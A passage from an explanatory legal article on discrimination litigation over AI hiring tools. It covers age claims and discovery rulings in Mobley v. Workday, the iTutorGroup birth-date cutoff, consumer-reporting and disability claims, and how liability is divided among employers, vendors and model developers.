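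Age claims are also easier for employers to defend. The employer can show that its practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and doesn't have to prove business necessity. The Supreme Court explained in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that this defense doesn't depend on whether the employer could have reached its goal in another way. If rerunning an agent revealed an equally good configuration with less impact on older applicants, that finding would therefore help a plaintiff less than similar evidence would under Title VII.

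Courts disagree on whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age law. Workday pointed out that the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that they can't, according to the trade publication HR Dive. It also argued that an earlier California ruling in applicants' favor had deferred to the EEOC's interpretation, which courts no longer have to do since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. Bussing replies that courts may still agree with an agency's interpretation.

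Judge Lin refused to dismiss the age claims in March 2026, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. Federal courts in Illinois and Florida would dismiss such an age claim by an applicant because they have to follow the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits.

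Lack of data could be a bigger obstacle than the law. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained don't include it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation year could serve as a proxy for age. This works for most people who finished college in their early twenties. But someone who graduated in 2015 at age 45 would be 56 in 2026, and a tester who assumed she graduated at 22 would estimate her age as 33. Employers that want to test for adverse impact by age should therefore ask applicants for their age on the same voluntary form that asks for race and sex.

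### What evidence the parties could get

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* have had trouble getting the records they would need to calculate impact ratios. Early on, they asked for data on the race, sex or age of people in the datasets that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in a 2025 discovery order.

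On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and Workday had not given it to a regulator. Workday did not waive the privilege by telling customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, because it only mentioned the tests.

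Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' records about applicants. Under Workday's contract, the customer owns this data, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The contract allows Workday to produce the data under a court order, but Beeler found that this did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday had no right to get it on demand. In 2025, Lin had thought that Workday could probably obtain what it needed to notify applicants. Some of the employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday.

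The plaintiffs did get some records. In 2025 Judge Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had turned on its AI features, including Spotlight and Fetch, according to HR Dive. Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports and its documents from the OFCCP. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these documents could show whether it knew about possible disparities.

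The missing analysis doesn't tell us much about whether the software is fair. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused any disparity. Difficulty getting data was one reason the analysis was missing, but the plaintiffs' lawyers may also be partly to blame. According to Law360, Lin said in January 2026 that the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

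Beeler's ruling gives employers a reason to have lawyers direct their tests, which Maatman and colleagues recommend. But the testing an agent needs won't always qualify for protection from disclosure. A weekly check used to decide whether managers may keep using certain instructions has a business purpose, and New York City requires employers to publish their audit results. An employer also can't normally keep a test secret and then cite its results to prove that the agent is fair. An employer that wants credit in California for anti-bias testing should plan to disclose at least some of it.

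### Claims that needed no impact test

The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. One applicant discovered this when she resubmitted the same application with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

The birth-date cutoff was disparate treatment, so the EEOC didn't need selection rates or a significance test. Creel and Rynarzewska's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* calls the case the agency's first AI hiring discrimination lawsuit, although such a cutoff doesn't require AI. If a manager typed the same cutoff into an agent's instructions, a saved copy of those instructions would be enough to prove disparate treatment.

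*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, relies on consumer-reporting law. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold creates profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people rights to see and dispute the reports that companies compile about them for employers. The plaintiffs have to show that the law covers Eightfold's scores and that the company didn't follow it, but not that any group did worse, so even perfect impact ratios would not be a defense. The same legal theory could apply to an agent that collects information about applicants beyond what they submit and passes a score to an employer.

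Creel and Rynarzewska describe two other cases that don't depend on group statistics. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant alleged that an AI video interview was an illegal lie detector test under Massachusetts law. The judge let the claim go forward, and the parties settled. In the other case, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in March 2025 against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom an AI interview tool allegedly advised to "practice active listening". A tool can work badly for one disabled applicant even if its overall selection rates look fine.

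### Employer, vendor or model developer

The employer is the most obvious defendant. In August 2025, a Black applicant sued Sirius XM in Michigan over its use of another company's AI screening software (*Harper v. Sirius XM*). An employer in such a case can't expect to avoid liability by blaming the software. Under Connecticut law, an employer's use of automated hiring technology has not been a defense to a discrimination claim since October 2026, according to Mills.

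None of the hiring cases above has produced a ruling about a general-purpose language model. The closest ruling is about research grants. In May 2026, a federal judge in New York rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for ending grants because of their viewpoint. Creel and Rynarzewska expect employers to try a similar argument and think it could easily fail too. The grants case was about the Constitution, so it doesn't bind a court in a hiring case, but it would be strange if an employer could avoid responsibility more easily by using a chatbot than by hiring a recruiter.

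Vendors could also be liable if other courts adopt Lin's approach. Her ruling relied partly on Workday's website, which advertised that the software could move candidates forward automatically. A vendor that promises its agent will screen applicants by itself would struggle to argue in court that its customers make all the decisions.

The legal position of the company that developed the underlying model is much less clear. Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's hiring agent, which runs on a model the vendor rents from a developer. The model may evaluate the applicants, unlike a spreadsheet. But the retailer delegated its screening to the vendor, and the developer may not know that the retailer exists. The developer would be closer to Workday's position if it sold a recruiting agent directly to employers. If a manager pastes resumes into a chatbot that wasn't marketed for hiring, it is harder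 to argue that the employer delegated hiring to the developer.

Contracts can determine which company ends up paying. Creel and Rynarzewska warn that indemnity clauses written before *Mobley* almost certainly don't cover a vendor's liability as a legal agent. They advise employers to negotiate for audit rights and access to data. For an AI agent, the contract should also require the vendor to save each model version and its built-in instructions, because an employer can't rerun a disputed decision without them.
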